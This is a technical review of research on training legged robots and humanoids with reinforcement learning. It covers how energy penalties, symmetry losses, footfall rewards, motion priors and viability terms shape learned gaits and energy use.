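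Suppose the two motors exert forces of (2.5, −2), giving a speed of 0.5, and training adjusts the forces directly. If the task reward is −|v − 1| and the energy cost is squared effort, g_R is (−1, −1) and g_E is (5, −4). A step based only on g_E would move the forces in the direction (−5, 4), which saves energy but lowers the speed. Removing the part of g_E that conflicts with g_R leaves (4.5, −4.5), which β shrinks to (1, −1). The complete update is α × (0, 2). The second motor pushes backward less, the first motor's force stays the same, and the speed rises as fast as it would without the energy step.

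Peri and colleagues tested PEGrad on ten simulated tasks with three seeds each. Six tasks used four-legged bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, and four used a humanoid from HumanoidBench. On average, PEGrad reduced energy use, measured as summed absolute torque, by 64% compared with training without an energy cost, at a similar task reward. This is not the same as a 64% saving in battery power. On four of the six four-legged tasks, PEGrad also achieved a better combination of reward and torque than any of the fixed weights.

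An alternative version removed the conflicting part only when the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, and it did not limit the size of the energy step. It earned almost no reward on the humanoid tasks because the robot fell over without using its motors much. Peri and colleagues suspect the missing limit was the cause.

A real Go2 walking at 0.5 m/s drew 19.7% less current with PEGrad than with the best fixed weight found. When it stood still, it drew about the same current with either. The saving while walking was about 25% on concrete and 8% on grass, from two trials each.

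PEGrad assumes that updates are small, because the energy step leaves task performance unchanged only close to the current policy. If two gaits do exactly equally well on the task and the true task gradient is zero, the formula for g_E⊥ would divide by zero. In practice, PEGrad estimates gradients from samples, and sampling noise keeps the estimated task gradient from being exactly zero. But then the task direction that PEGrad protects from the energy step is partly noise.

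### How much performance to give up

With any of these methods, the designer still has to decide how much task performance a more natural gait is worth. In the earlier example, the strange gait earns 1.2 per step with a squared torque of 10, and the ordinary gait earns 1.0 with a squared torque of 2. A schedule selects the ordinary gait only if its final weight on squared torque exceeds 0.025 and training can get from one gait to the other. A required reward of 1.0 also favours the ordinary gait, but a required reward of 1.1 rules it out. EIPO would keep the strange gait if its task-only policy had found it, and PEGrad avoids any step that lowers the task reward. Both methods put the task strictly first, so they suit a designer who wants a fast robot with a long battery life, but not one who would accept a slower robot in return for an ordinary gait.

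A policy can also save energy and still move unnaturally. Peri and colleagues trained policies without a separate reward for style. One walked on two legs and dragged the other two, and another raised its body to reduce torque and took short, rapid steps. For the real Go2, they added a reward for gaits similar to those recorded from the manufacturer's controller.

The task reward in simulation may also be the wrong measure of what the designer gives up by penalizing energy. In Kordos and colleagues' simulations, the energy penalty lowered the average terrain level from 3.72 to 3.11. On the real robot, the penalized policy completed a course of two platforms and a ramp in four of five attempts, while the unpenalized policy failed all five. The unpenalized gait spent about a quarter of the time with no foot on the ground, which left little room for timing errors. When Kordos and colleagues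 added a 20-millisecond delay in simulation, the unpenalized policy's velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the penalized policy's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

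## Experiments that trained gaits with an energy cost

Kordos and colleagues' comparison of penalized and unpenalized policies on the Go2 also gives the clearest evidence of what an energy cost does to a gait. Both policies had to follow the same velocity commands over the same terrain, within the same limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, changes in action and body tilt. Neither reward had a term for footfalls, foot height or time in the air. The only difference was the penalty on absolute mechanical power. The team trained 12 seeds of each policy.

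Adding the penalty changed the robot's gait from a bound to a trot and reduced its cost of transport on flat ground from 1.18 ± 0.06 to 0.28 ± 0.01 (95% confidence intervals across seeds). With the penalty, the robot lifted its feet about 2.3 cm on flat ground and 5.7 cm on uneven ground, whereas without it the robot lifted them high everywhere. On the real robot, the estimated cost of transport on flat ground fell by about half, from 1.49 to 0.73.

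### Taking the energy term away

Fu and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the A1. Their reward for each step was

r = −20|v − v_target| − u² − ω² − 0.04P + 20v_target

where v is the forward speed, u is the sideways speed, ω is the turning rate and P is the signed power of the 12 motors. The last term is the survival bonus. A robot that stands still loses 20v_target for missing the target speed and gains the same amount for staying up, so it scores zero. A robot that moves at the target speed keeps the whole bonus, minus the energy cost. During training, the robot did learn to stand still first, after about 500 of the 15,000 iterations, and then began to move.

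The energy cost was a small part of the finished policies' reward. At a target speed of 0.9 m/s, the robot used about 40 W, which subtracted 1.6 per step from a bonus of 18. Yet all the policies trained without this term tapped the ground at high frequency, which wastes energy and could burn out a real robot's motors. One fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. Fu and colleagues give footfall plots for these policies, but don't report their energy use or the number of training runs.

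On the Go1, Liang and colleagues varied the weight of their distance-averaged energy term. With a weight of 0, the robot bounced at every speed, with all four feet landing and leaving the ground almost together. With a weight of 1, it walked at low speeds and trotted at higher ones. The term also replaced bouncing with trotting on rough slopes. When the robot had to follow a semicircle without correcting its position, the policy trained with the energy term drifted off course more slowly. Liang and colleagues attribute this to fewer movements unrelated to the task.

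Without an energy cost, three similar Unitree robots learned three different gaits: bounding, tapping and bouncing. With an energy cost, all three moved their legs in diagonal pairs at about 1 m/s. One would expect this if the task reward does not determine the gait and the energy cost acts as a regularizer. The projects also used different simulators and terrain, which may explain some of the variety in the unpenalized gaits, but each project changed only the energy term in its own comparison.

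### A gait for each speed

Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, using the same penalty weight for all three. The robot walked at 0.375 m/s, trotted at 0.9 m/s and bounced at 1.5 m/s. The real robot's feet landed in the same order as in simulation. In the walk, that order was right front, left hind, left front, right hind, which matches a horse's walk.

The team compared the energy used per metre with that of a model-based controller, which plans the forces on the feet for a footfall pattern that the designer sets.

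| Target speed (m/s) | Gait | Learned policy (J/m) | Model-based controller (J/m) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 | 65% |
| 0.9 | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 | 47% |
| 1.5 | Bounce | 90.7 | 93.9 | 3% |

The learned policy clearly used less energy to walk and trot than the hand-designed controller, which is not designed to save energy when it swings a foot forward. But the two controllers differ in so many ways that the table doesn't show how much of the saving came from the energy term. The saving at the highest speed is too small to mean much, since the learned policy also moved about 3% slower than the hand-designed controller.

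The model-based controller is better evidence that changing gait saves energy. Fu and colleagues made it walk, trot and bounce over overlapping ranges of speed. Walking used the least energy at low speeds, trotting at medium speeds and bouncing at high speeds. This pattern resembles the horse measurements discussed later.

They also compared the robot with animals by Froude number. At its three speeds, the real A1 had Froude numbers of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 that they list for sheep at gait transitions. Much of this match comes from the team's choice of speeds, because they did not look for the speeds at which the robot itself would change gait. Other animals match less well, with trot values of 0.50 for dogs and 0.61 for horses. By the rule given earlier for horses and other mammals, a body of the A1's size should still be walking at 0.9 m/s.

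Training one policy for all speeds was harder. When Fu and colleagues varied the target speed at random during training, the policy learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at high speeds, where they considered a trot inefficient. They suspect that learning to move and learning several gaits at once was too difficult. They then had the policy imitate the three separate policies, each at its own speed, and gradually phased out the imitation. The final policy changed gait smoothly as the target speed rose, but it had already been trained to imitate all three gaits.

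Liang and colleagues set out to train a single policy without such examples, using the distance-averaged energy term described earlier. Their full reward was

R = (tracking reward + α × energy term) × exp(−other penalties)

The energy term and the reward for matching the commanded forward speed both lie between 0 and 1, so the guideline is to weight them about equally (α = 1). With that setting, the physical Go1 robot went through four gaits as its commanded speed rose to 2.5 m/s.

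| Speed (m/s) | Gait | Contact with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.4 | Four-beat walk | Feet land one at a time |
| 0.4 to 1.1 | Two-beat walk | Diagonal pairs, with moments when all four feet are down |
| 1.1 to 1.7 | Trot | Diagonal pairs, with one pair down at a time |
| Above 1.7 | Flying trot | Diagonal pairs, with moments when no foot is down |

The last three gaits have the same footfall order and differ mainly in duty factor. By footfall order, then, Liang and colleagues' policy learned a walk and a trot, and so did the single policy that Fu and colleagues counted as a failure. The two teams disagree about whether a fast trot is efficient.

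With α at 0.5, the cost of transport stayed much higher than with α at 1, and with α at 1.5, the robot stopped moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 m/s. Setting α to 1 also worked on a simulated ANYmal C, a much heavier robot, which changed from walking to trotting as it sped up.

In *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Issa, Singh and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with the AlienGo, a larger Unitree robot. They based their energy term on Liang and colleagues' but split control of the robot between two policies. Every half second, one policy chooses gait settings such as leg timing, stepping rate and body height, and it receives a reward for saving energy. The other drives the joints to carry out those settings. The first policy's reward also depends on how well the second performs, so that the robot does not save energy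 by crouching or by following commands poorly. After training, the robot paced at low speeds, used a four-beat walk at moderate speeds and trotted at high speeds.

The studies' results differ most at low speeds. Fu and colleagues' and Liang and colleagues' robots walked, Issa and colleagues' robot paced, and Kordos and colleagues' robot trotted, as it did at every commanded speed. Kordos and colleagues suggest that their robot always trotted because they penalized energy per second rather than per metre. That would explain the difference from Liang and colleagues' result, but Fu and colleagues also penalized energy per second, and even their single policy for all speeds learned to walk at low speeds. Terrain may also have played a part, since Kordos and colleagues trained on stairs and platforms.

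### Whether the fastest gait is a gallop

Fu and colleagues describe the bounce as similar to a gallop and group it with the canter and gallop when comparing the robot with animals. They report that the robot galloped for the first few seconds at its highest speed, with its two front legs leaving the ground first and landing first. It then switched to a gait in which all four feet landed at about the same time and the robot spent about half of each cycle in the air.

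By the earlier definitions, that gait is a pronk, not a gallop. Even the first few seconds may have been a bound, if the front feet landed together. The experiment therefore does not show that saving energy produces a gallop. It also does not show that the pronk used less energy than a gallop would have, because the model-based controller's fast gait also moved all four legs together and the team did not test a gallop.

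Liang and colleagues' results make the bounce more puzzling. Their similar robot bounced when trained without an energy term, and adding the term produced a flying trot at high speed. The energy formulas may explain the difference. When a robot bounces, its motors absorb energy on landing and supply it again at take-off. A bounce could therefore incur a small penalty under Fu and colleagues' signed formula and a large one under Liang and colleagues' formula, which uses absolute values. Neither team tested this, and their robots, terrain and training methods also differed.

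*Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, by Yu, Turk and Liu, trained a simulated quadruped with an energy cost. At 2 m/s it always trotted. At 7 m/s it trotted or galloped depending on the random seed, so the energy cost did not determine which of the two gaits it learned.

### Physical support for heavy penalties

Yu and colleagues wanted a larger energy penalty than designers normally use. In their view, designers keep the penalty low for fear that the character will not learn to move, and it then has almost no effect on how much torque the character uses. Their reward subtracted the square root of the sum of the squared torques, multiplied by a weight of 0.15 to 0.4. To make learning possible at these weights, they held the character up at first and gradually withdrew the support.

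The support acts on the pelvis, like an invisible spring and a helping hand. The spring pulls the character back when it drifts sideways. The hand pushes it forward, with a force proportional to how far its speed is below the target. The character still has to avoid falling forward or backward. The support fades as follows:

1. Within each training episode, the support weakens every 3 seconds, so the policy practises with a range of strengths.
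2. After each update, the program checks that the character can stay balanced for at least 6 seconds and that its average reward is at least 70% of what it earned with full support.
3. If it passes both checks, the whole range moves to weaker support.
4. Once the support is negligible, training finishes without it.

The check on reward is there because a character could pass the balance check by standing still.

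Other kinds of support worked badly. When Yu and colleagues put a wall on each side of the character and slowly moved the walls apart, the character learned to lean on a wall. It leaned further as the gap grew, until the walls were too far apart and it fell. A treadmill did not help either, perhaps because matching the belt's speed was as hard as walking.

The second part of the method is a symmetry loss. For each state in the training data, the program computes the policy's actions for that state and for its mirror image. The loss is the squared difference between the second action and the mirror image of the first. The loss still allows a lopsided gait when there is a reason for one. A humanoid carrying 10 kg in its right hand learned to move its left side more vigorously to compensate.

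With both parts in place, Yu and colleagues trained four kinds of character:

- **The lower half of a biped** walked at 1 m/s and ran at 5 m/s, with moments when both feet were off the ground.
- **The quadruped** trotted or galloped, as described above.
- **A six-legged creature** used all its legs at 2 m/s. At 4 m/s it lifted the front pair and ran on the other four.
- **A full humanoid** walked forward and backward with its arms mostly relaxed, and swung them when running at 5 m/s.

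The team then removed each part for the biped and the humanoid. Without the support, the characters typically learned to fall slowly or stand still, with or without the symmetry loss. With the support but without the symmetry loss, they could move but were usually lopsided, and learning took longer. The table compares the successful policies. Asymmetry is the difference between the average torques of the two legs, divided by their mean.

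| Task | Torque, full method | Torque, no symmetry loss | Asymmetry, full method | Asymmetry, no symmetry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walk | 2.01 | 2.98 | 0.015 | 0.113 |
| Biped run | 5.57 | 6.05 | 0.003 | 0.498 |
| Humanoid walk | 6.20 | 7.84 | 0.008 | 0.069 |
| Humanoid run | 17.10 | 18.56 | 0.014 | 0.039 |

The symmetrical gaits used 8 to 33% less torque, so the energy cost already penalised them less. Training seems to have settled on the lopsided gaits because it failed to find the symmetrical ones.

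The biped learned to walk without support or the symmetry loss when Yu and colleagues cut the penalty weight from 0.4 to 0.1. The resulting gait was jerky and used a torque of 5.96, three times as much as with the full method. At the original weight, the extra torque would have reduced the reward by about 1.6 per step, as much as missing the target speed by half a metre per second.

The low-penalty policy also trained without support, and Yu and colleagues did not train a supported character with a low penalty, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the heavier penalty. The penalty alone evidently did not eliminate the lopsidedness, since the walk with the heavy penalty and no symmetry loss had an asymmetry of 0.113, compared with 0.042 for the low-penalty walk.

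### What an energy cost needs beside it

Fu and colleagues' successful policies had all trained on slightly uneven terrain. Their other ablation kept the energy term but made the ground perfectly flat. All 10 training runs produced unnatural and unstable gaits, and the two examples they show have a tilted body. So in this experiment, an ordinary gait required both the energy cost and uneven ground. They also found that the bumps made the robot lift its feet higher. On a flat floor, nothing penalizes a foot that barely clears the ground, and lifting it less probably saves energy.

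The walk became irregular when bumps were sharper and friction, payload and motor strength varied more. The real robot crossed rocks and unstable planks without a fixed footfall pattern, stepping over obstacles as its feet met them.

Liang and colleagues did get ordinary gaits from training on flat ground, but they too found that the energy term was not enough. They added penalties for limbs hitting the ground, joints leaving their permitted range, rapid changes in action and a tilted body. Bumpy ground and extra penalties both seem to rule out gaits that save energy in ways the designer does not want.

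Kordos and colleagues used limits on the joints and motors for this purpose. When they kept the energy penalty but removed the limits, the policy exploited inaccuracies in the simulator. Its cost of transport was 1.53, compared with 1.18 for the policy with limits but no energy penalty. In the worst case, a joint exceeded one of its limits in 53% of time steps. An energy penalty can therefore fail to save energy if training leads the policy to move in ways the simulator models incorrectly.

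Adding rules about the gait itself was less useful. Kordos and colleagues set requirements for how long each foot stays in the air and how many feet touch the ground at once. With these rules, the penalized robot kept a bounding gait and its cost of transport was 0.43, compared with 0.28 without them.

### Saving energy within the same gait

In the experiments so far, the energy cost mostly changed which gait the robot used. Two newer projects reduced energy use without changing the gait's general form.

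*Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) trained Husky v.2, a simulated four-legged robot whose real counterpart has propellers at its knees. Its new reward term depends on how gently a foot would land. When a foot hits the ground at velocity v, the impulse it receives is proportional to Λ, the inertia that the ground meets at the foot. If the joints were locked, the ground would meet a larger inertia, Λ_L. The impact mitigation factor compares the two:

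ξ = det(I − ΛΛ_L⁻¹), with a reward of −log(1 − ξ)

I is the identity matrix. ξ runs from 0, when the free joints absorb none of the impact, to 1, when they absorb all of it. If the free joints reduce the impulse by 80% in each of three independent directions, ξ is 0.8³, or about 0.51, and the reward is about 0.72.

The factor depends on the robot's posture rather than its motor activity, so it is not an energy cost, and a robot could earn this reward while standing still. Any energy saving comes indirectly, from postures in which the legs yield on landing.

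The experiment added the impact term to two rewards. One rewarded the robot for imitating recorded dog motion, and the other was a hand-designed list of terms that already included a very small torque penalty. The table gives the cost of transport before and after adding the impact term.

| Terrain and original reward | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, recorded motion | 1.63 → 1.33 | 1.22 → 1.08 | 1.06 → 1.03 |
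| Flat, hand-designed | 1.08 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.66 |
| Rough, recorded motion | 1.49 → 1.38 | 1.24 → 0.99 | 1.323 → 1.322 |
| Rough, hand-designed | 1.37 → 1.11 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.56 → 0.54 |

The cost fell in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.1% and about 20%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 32%" matches the upper end of the reductions in joint torque, but none of the reductions in cost. In the examples shown, the robot trotted both with and without the term.

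These savings are less certain than they look. With the hand-designed reward and no impact term, the robot's cost of transport at 2 m/s was 0.83 on flat ground and 0.56 on rough ground. Crossing rough ground should not take less energy, so something other than the impact term affected the results at least as much as that term did. The paper reports no spread across random seeds and no results from the real robot.

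Choi and colleagues give a much more careful account of a temporary energy penalty. They trained the G1, a Unitree humanoid with 29 motors. Early in training, they tilted gravity by 5 degrees while keeping the floor flat, to imitate the downhill slope that passive dynamic walkers use. For a 33 kg robot, this is equivalent to a forward push of about 28 N, which supplies about 28 J for every metre walked. The robot's motors normally did about 107 J of positive work per metre at 1 m/s, so the tilt could replace about a quarter of that work.

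Two reward terms accompanied the tilt. One penalized positive work by the motors, and the other, the velocity band, gave a constant reward for any forward speed between 0.05 and 1 m/s. The tilt and both terms then faded to zero, and the last 44% of training used ordinary gravity and the ordinary reward. The ordinary reward included a small penalty on absolute power throughout training, so even the baseline policy was penalized for using energy. The temporary penalty on positive work had a weight 25 times as large.

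The table gives the final cost of transport, averaged over five seeds.

| Early training | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.502 | 0.579 |
| Velocity band | 0.451 | 0.449 | 0.486 | 0.558 |
| Velocity band and work penalty | 0.426 | 0.422 | 0.455 | 0.510 |
| Velocity band and tilt | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| All three | 0.416 | 0.405 | 0.436 | 0.491 |

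The full method lowered the energy cost by 6.8% at the slowest speed and 15.2% at the fastest, with no measurable loss of accuracy in following commands. The second and third rows isolate the work penalty, which lowered the cost by 5 to 9%. Kordos and colleagues found a much larger saving of 76%, but they compared an energy penalty with no penalty.

The extra penalty was no longer active when training ended. All five groups of policies finished with the same reward, yet those that had learned to walk under the penalty still used less energy. The gait a policy learns early on evidently limits what it learns later, as the two-motor example suggested.

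Velocity-band training led to regular stepping 2.7 to 4 times earlier than the baseline. The tilt did not make the robot start stepping sooner, but it made the final gait more energy-efficient when it was moderate and temporary. At 8 degrees, one of three runs failed. When a 5-degree tilt was left on for the whole of training, the cost of transport at 2 m/s doubled once the robot had to walk under normal gravity.

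The velocity band was essential. Without it, the robot trained with the tilt and the work penalty either moved forward on one leg, far from the commanded speed, or used much more energy to walk. A work penalty can encourage the robot to do less of the task, and the band prevented this by rewarding only forward movement.

On the real G1, the full method reduced the energy used in forward walking by 4.5%, which is within the variation between trials. The reduction was 16.3% when both policies were also rewarded for resembling recorded human walking. Backward walking did not improve noticeably in either case. The team tested only one policy per condition on the robot, so these figures are less reliable than the simulated ones.

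### How the studies judged what is natural

These studies measured energy savings much better than they measured how natural the gaits looked. Fu and colleagues judged their flat-ground gaits unnatural by eye. For the successful gaits, they relied on footfall patterns and Froude numbers. Yu and colleagues measured torque and symmetry, but a symmetrical, energy-efficient gait can still look odd. They concede that their characters move less convincingly than characters animated from recorded motion.

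Liang et al. and Kordos et al. instead checked whether the learned gait was the one that earlier modelling work had identified as the most efficient at that speed. This is a sensible test of whether the energy term worked, but it tests naturalness only if animals also choose their gaits to save energy, which needs its own evidence.

Gaits with the same label can also differ in the order of their footfalls. Liang and colleagues say the feet in their robot's four-beat walk land in the order left front, right front, left hind, right hind. In a horse's walk, each hind foot is followed by the front foot on the same side. If Liang and colleagues' description is exact, the robot's order differs from a walking horse's and is closer to that of a gallop, although the robot was moving at less than 0.4 m/s.

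Choi and colleagues examined each joint's share of the work as well as footfalls. In human walking, the ankle and the hip each supply 40 to 50% of the positive power, and the knee supplies 14 to 17%. In the baseline humanoid, the ankle supplied only 5.4% of the positive work of the main leg joints, and the knee supplied 30.9%. Training with the full method changed these shares to 5.1% and 34.0%, slightly further from the human pattern. The comparison is imperfect because the human figures include energy returned by tendons, which the robot lacks. But the policy that used less energy was also hard to tell apart from the baseline by eye, and both walked with bent knees.

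## Faults that energy costs leave, and the terms added to correct them

The humanoid that Choi and colleagues trained to save energy still walked with bent knees. To remove faults like this, designers usually add a reward term for each one, so the reward ends up with many terms.

In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) train 50 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, using a typical reward with 23 terms: two for matching a commanded velocity, two survival bonuses and 19 penalties. Only two of the penalties measure energy, one through squared torque and the other through positive power. The rest concern body height and tilt, joint positions and speeds, command smoothness, collisions and foot movement.

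### Reading a reward table

The coefficients multiply quantities in different units, so their sizes don't show how much each penalty matters. The coefficient for errors in body height is 30, which is 75,000 times the coefficient of 0.0004 for squared torque, but this doesn't make height 75,000 times as important. The table shows how much some of the penalties would subtract from a small quadruped's reward, using invented but plausible amounts of movement. Perfect velocity tracking adds 3 to the same reward.

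| Penalty | Coefficient | Example | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints away from their default angles, squared | 20 | 0.2 rad | 0.8 |
| Change in action, squared | 3 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Error in body height, squared | 30 | 5 cm | 0.075 |
| Joint acceleration, squared | 0.000005 | 100 rad/s² | 0.05 |
| Torque, squared | 0.0004 | 10 N·m | 0.04 |
| Positive power per joint | 0.0004 | 20 W | 0.008 |

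In this example, the height penalty is less than twice the torque penalty. The joint acceleration penalty is larger than the torque penalty, although its coefficient is 80 times smaller. The balance also changes with the robot. At 50 N·m, a plausible torque for a large humanoid, the torque penalty would be 1.0 unless the designer rescaled it.

Only differences between gaits matter, so even the amounts subtracted don't show which terms shape the gait. If two gaits both lose 0.8 for posture, but one loses 0.04 for torque and the other 0.12, the torque penalty determines which scores higher.

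With 19 penalties, a robot could easily do best by falling over at once. To prevent this, Bohlinger and Peters multiply the penalties by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as the robot improves, and they replace a negative total with zero before adding one of the survival bonuses. But once the penalties cancel the rest of the reward, moving even worse doesn't reduce the total further. Margolis and Agrawal (2022), in *Walk These Ways*, avoid this by multiplying the task reward by an exponential of the penalties, as Liang and colleagues also did. The reward then stays positive, and every increase in a penalty still lowers it.

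### Dragging feet

An energy cost can make a robot drag its feet, because lifting them takes work and brings no benefit on a flat floor. If the moving part of a leg has a mass of 0.5 kg, lifting it 8 cm takes about 0.4 J. Eight lifts a second would take about 3 W, compared with the 40 W or so that Fu and colleagues' robot used at a trot.

One remedy is a target for foot height, which *Isaac Sim-to-Real* sets at 8 cm. Xing and colleagues compared their method with a 21-term reward that includes a more careful version, which multiplies each foot's distance from a height of 7 cm by the foot's horizontal speed. This penalizes a foot that swings forward at 1 m/s only 2 cm off the ground, but not a planted foot.

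Air-time terms discourage short, tapping steps, a related fault. Bohlinger and Peters add a penalty when a foot lands after less than 0.4 seconds in the air, and they scale this limit to the robot's size.

The other common remedy is to train on varied terrain, which lets the robot adjust how high it lifts its feet. The Go2 that Kordos and colleagues trained with an energy penalty lifted its feet higher only on uneven ground, whereas a fixed target of 7 or 8 cm requires the same lift everywhere. But training on varied terrain works only if the designer can predict and simulate the ground the robot will meet.

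Margolis and Agrawal instead made foot height a setting that a human operator can change while the robot walks, along with step frequency, body height, stance width and footfall timing. Although they trained their Go1 only on flat ground, it could climb stairs with high, slow steps. It needed a fast step frequency to sprint on slippery ground, and a low foot swing and wide stance helped it withstand shoves to its legs. No single setting worked for every task, and an energy cost measured on flat ground contains no information about stairs.

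### Lopsided and irregular footfalls

Yu and colleagues found that a heavy energy cost alone could leave a gait lopsided, and they added a symmetry loss to correct it. Another approach is to specify when each foot should be on the ground. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, did this for Cassie, a two-legged robot. Their reward runs on a repeating clock, and at each point φ in the cycle it subtracts, for each foot,

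S(φ) × force on the foot + (1 − S(φ)) × speed of the foot

S is 1 when the foot should swing and 0 when it should be planted, and it changes smoothly between the two. The foot must not press on the ground while swinging or slide while planted.

The share of the cycle each foot spends swinging and the delay between the feet then determine most gaits. With a delay of half a cycle, the robot walks if each foot swings for 40% of the cycle, because both feet are briefly on the ground between steps. It runs if each foot swings for 60%, because both are briefly in the air. With no delay, the feet move together and the robot hops. Delays between zero and half a cycle produce a gallop, and skipping requires four phases instead of two.

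The policy also receives the clock as an input, since the reward depends on it. Siekmann and colleagues trained policies for all these gaits without recorded motion and ran them on the real Cassie. They still used a torque cost, smoothness penalties and a symmetry loss like Yu and colleagues'.

Margolis and Agrawal adapted the method to four legs, which let them compare how much power one policy used in different gaits. They also trained a policy without the terms for gait, posture and foot height, but kept the penalties on torque and smoothness.

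| Gait | Standing (W) | 1 m/s (W) | 2 m/s (W) | 3 m/s (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 9 | 24 | 53 | 98 |
| Pace | 13 | 25 | 55 | 99 |
| Pronk | 32 | 43 | 68 | 112 |
| Bound | 22 | 39 | 78 | 127 |
| No gait specified | 17 | 35 | 64 | 102 |

The policy free to choose its gait used 46% more power than the trot at 1 m/s and 21% more at 2 m/s. The difference at 3 m/s is within measurement variation. So a torque penalty did not lead this policy to the most efficient gait available, and telling the robot to trot saved more energy. The penalty may have been too light, or training may have settled on a poor gait early. Some of the saving could also come from the posture and foot-height terms that the free policy lacked.

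Footfall terms don't always produce the intended gait. In *Bridge the Gap*, Stasica, Bick and colleagues (2025) trained a Go2 to trot, pace or bound by changing only the symmetry term in its reward. When they tried to get a pronk the same way, the robot learned something like a trot. They trained only one seed per policy, so a pronk might have appeared with another seed.

### Hard landings and jerky commands

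A hard landing wastes some energy, but often too little for an energy cost to prevent it. If a foot hits the ground at 1 m/s and the impact stops a mass of 0.5 kg, the robot loses 0.25 J. Damage to gears and sensors can matter far more to the robot's owner than the lost energy. Designers therefore penalize hard landings directly, and Bohlinger and Peters penalize the feet's downward speed.

A soft-landing penalty doesn't guarantee soft landings. Xing and colleagues' 21-term reward included one, but on the real Go2 the resulting gait still hit the ground relatively hard. Training on ground that moves may help. Stasica and colleagues tested their robot on a 13-metre steel and concrete bridge that bounced up and down about twice a second. Policies trained on a simulated moving bridge put less force on the feet than policies trained on a rigid one. The gait also mattered. Policies with no symmetry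 term landed harder than the trotting ones, and the bound landed hardest.

Smoothness penalties target jerky commands. The basic version penalizes the squared difference between successive actions, but it can't tell a steady movement from a shake. Commands of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 change by the same amount at each step as commands of 0, 0.1 and 0. Margolis and Agrawal and Bohlinger and Peters both add a second penalty, on

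(aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂)²

where aₜ is the current action. It is zero for the steady movement and 0.04 for the shake. A heavy smoothness penalty may also slow the sudden corrections that a robot needs when it stumbles, so the weight again involves a compromise.

### Crouched and stiff postures

An energy cost can give only a weak incentive to correct a crouch, even though straighter legs should take less torque. In Margolis and Agrawal's measurements, trotting at 3 m/s took 102 W at a body height of 20 cm and 95 W at 40 cm, a difference smaller than the variation between measurements.

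Designers therefore set the posture directly, with a target body height and a penalty for moving joints away from their default angles. These terms can make a robot stiff. *GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project on humanoid running, gives each joint its own posture weight. On the G1, the weight is 50 for the shoulders and 0.01 for the knees, which discourages arm swing. On another humanoid, the Booster T1, the weight for swinging the shoulder forward or back is only 0.04. Yu and colleagues' humanoid, trained with a heavy energy cost, swung its arms when it ran. A posture penalty can suppress this kind of arm swing along with the flailing it is meant to prevent.

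### Learning from recorded motion

A designer can supply examples of good movement instead of listing everything a gait should avoid. The best-known such method is adversarial motion priors. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) applied it to a real A1 robot, using 4.5 seconds of motion recorded from a German Shepherd.

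The method trains a second network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator receives two successive states of the body and learns to output 1 if they come from the dog and −1 if they come from the robot. Its output D determines a style reward:

style reward = max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 for movement the discriminator classifies as the dog's, 0.75 for movement it can't classify (D = 0), and 0 for movement it classifies as the robot's. The total reward is 0.65 times the style reward plus 0.35 times a reward for matching the commanded velocity. As the policy improves, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences, which the policy can then correct. The robot doesn't have to follow any recording step by step, so it can still turn or change speed on command.

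Escontrela and colleagues compared a policy trained on dog motion with one trained on a reward containing 13 hand-designed style terms. The dog-motion policy followed forward velocity commands and had a lower cost of transport than the other, although its reward had no energy term. A third policy, rewarded only for following velocity commands, vibrated its legs so violently that the researchers did not try it on the real robot.

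The robot also changed gait with speed. In one example it paced at 0.8 m/s and trotted at 1.7 m/s, and in another it went from a pace to a canter. Escontrela and colleagues relate these changes to the way animals save energy. However, the dog recordings included pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place but no ordinary walk, so the robot's pacing at low speed may simply reflect the data.

Later comparisons suggest that the energy saving depends on the recordings and the robot. On the G1, Lin and colleagues found that a policy trained on human motion used more energy than their own policy over most of the speed range. It looked the most human of the policies they compared, but it ran in much the same style at every speed, leaving the ground even at walking speeds. A dog's movements may suit a 12 kg quadruped better than a person's movements suit a humanoid with different joints and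 no tendons.

### Changing gait to avoid a fall

Energy costs also don't directly measure stability. In *Viability leads to the emergence of gait transitions*, Shafiee, Bellegarda and Ijspeert (2024) asked whether a quadruped changes gait to save energy, to reduce the peak forces on its feet or to stay viable, meaning still able to avoid a fall.

Researchers trained a simulated A1 robot to walk and to trot on flat ground. Switching from walking to trotting as speed rose saved energy, but it also made strides more regular, reduced the rotation of the body and let the robot withstand harder sideways pushes. Energy savings and stability could each explain the switch, so tests on flat ground can't distinguish between these explanations.

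They then had the robot cross a row of eight gaps, each 14 to 20 cm wide, with only 14 cm of ground between them. It trotted up to the gaps and pronked across them. Its cost of transport rose from 0.84 to 0.93 and peak forces also rose, but its strides became more regular. Policies restricted to walking, trotting or bounding crossed successfully 48%, 13% and 25% of the time, respectively. A real A1 also switched from trotting to pronking and crossed gaps of up to 30 cm.

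Shafiee and colleagues trained 64 policies with every combination of four weights (zero, low, medium and high) on viability, energy and peak force. The best policy had a high weight on viability and low weights on the other two, and crossed 99.25% of gaps. A policy with a medium weight on viability and no energy or force term crossed 98.67%. A medium or high weight on energy made success much less likely, even with a high weight on viability.

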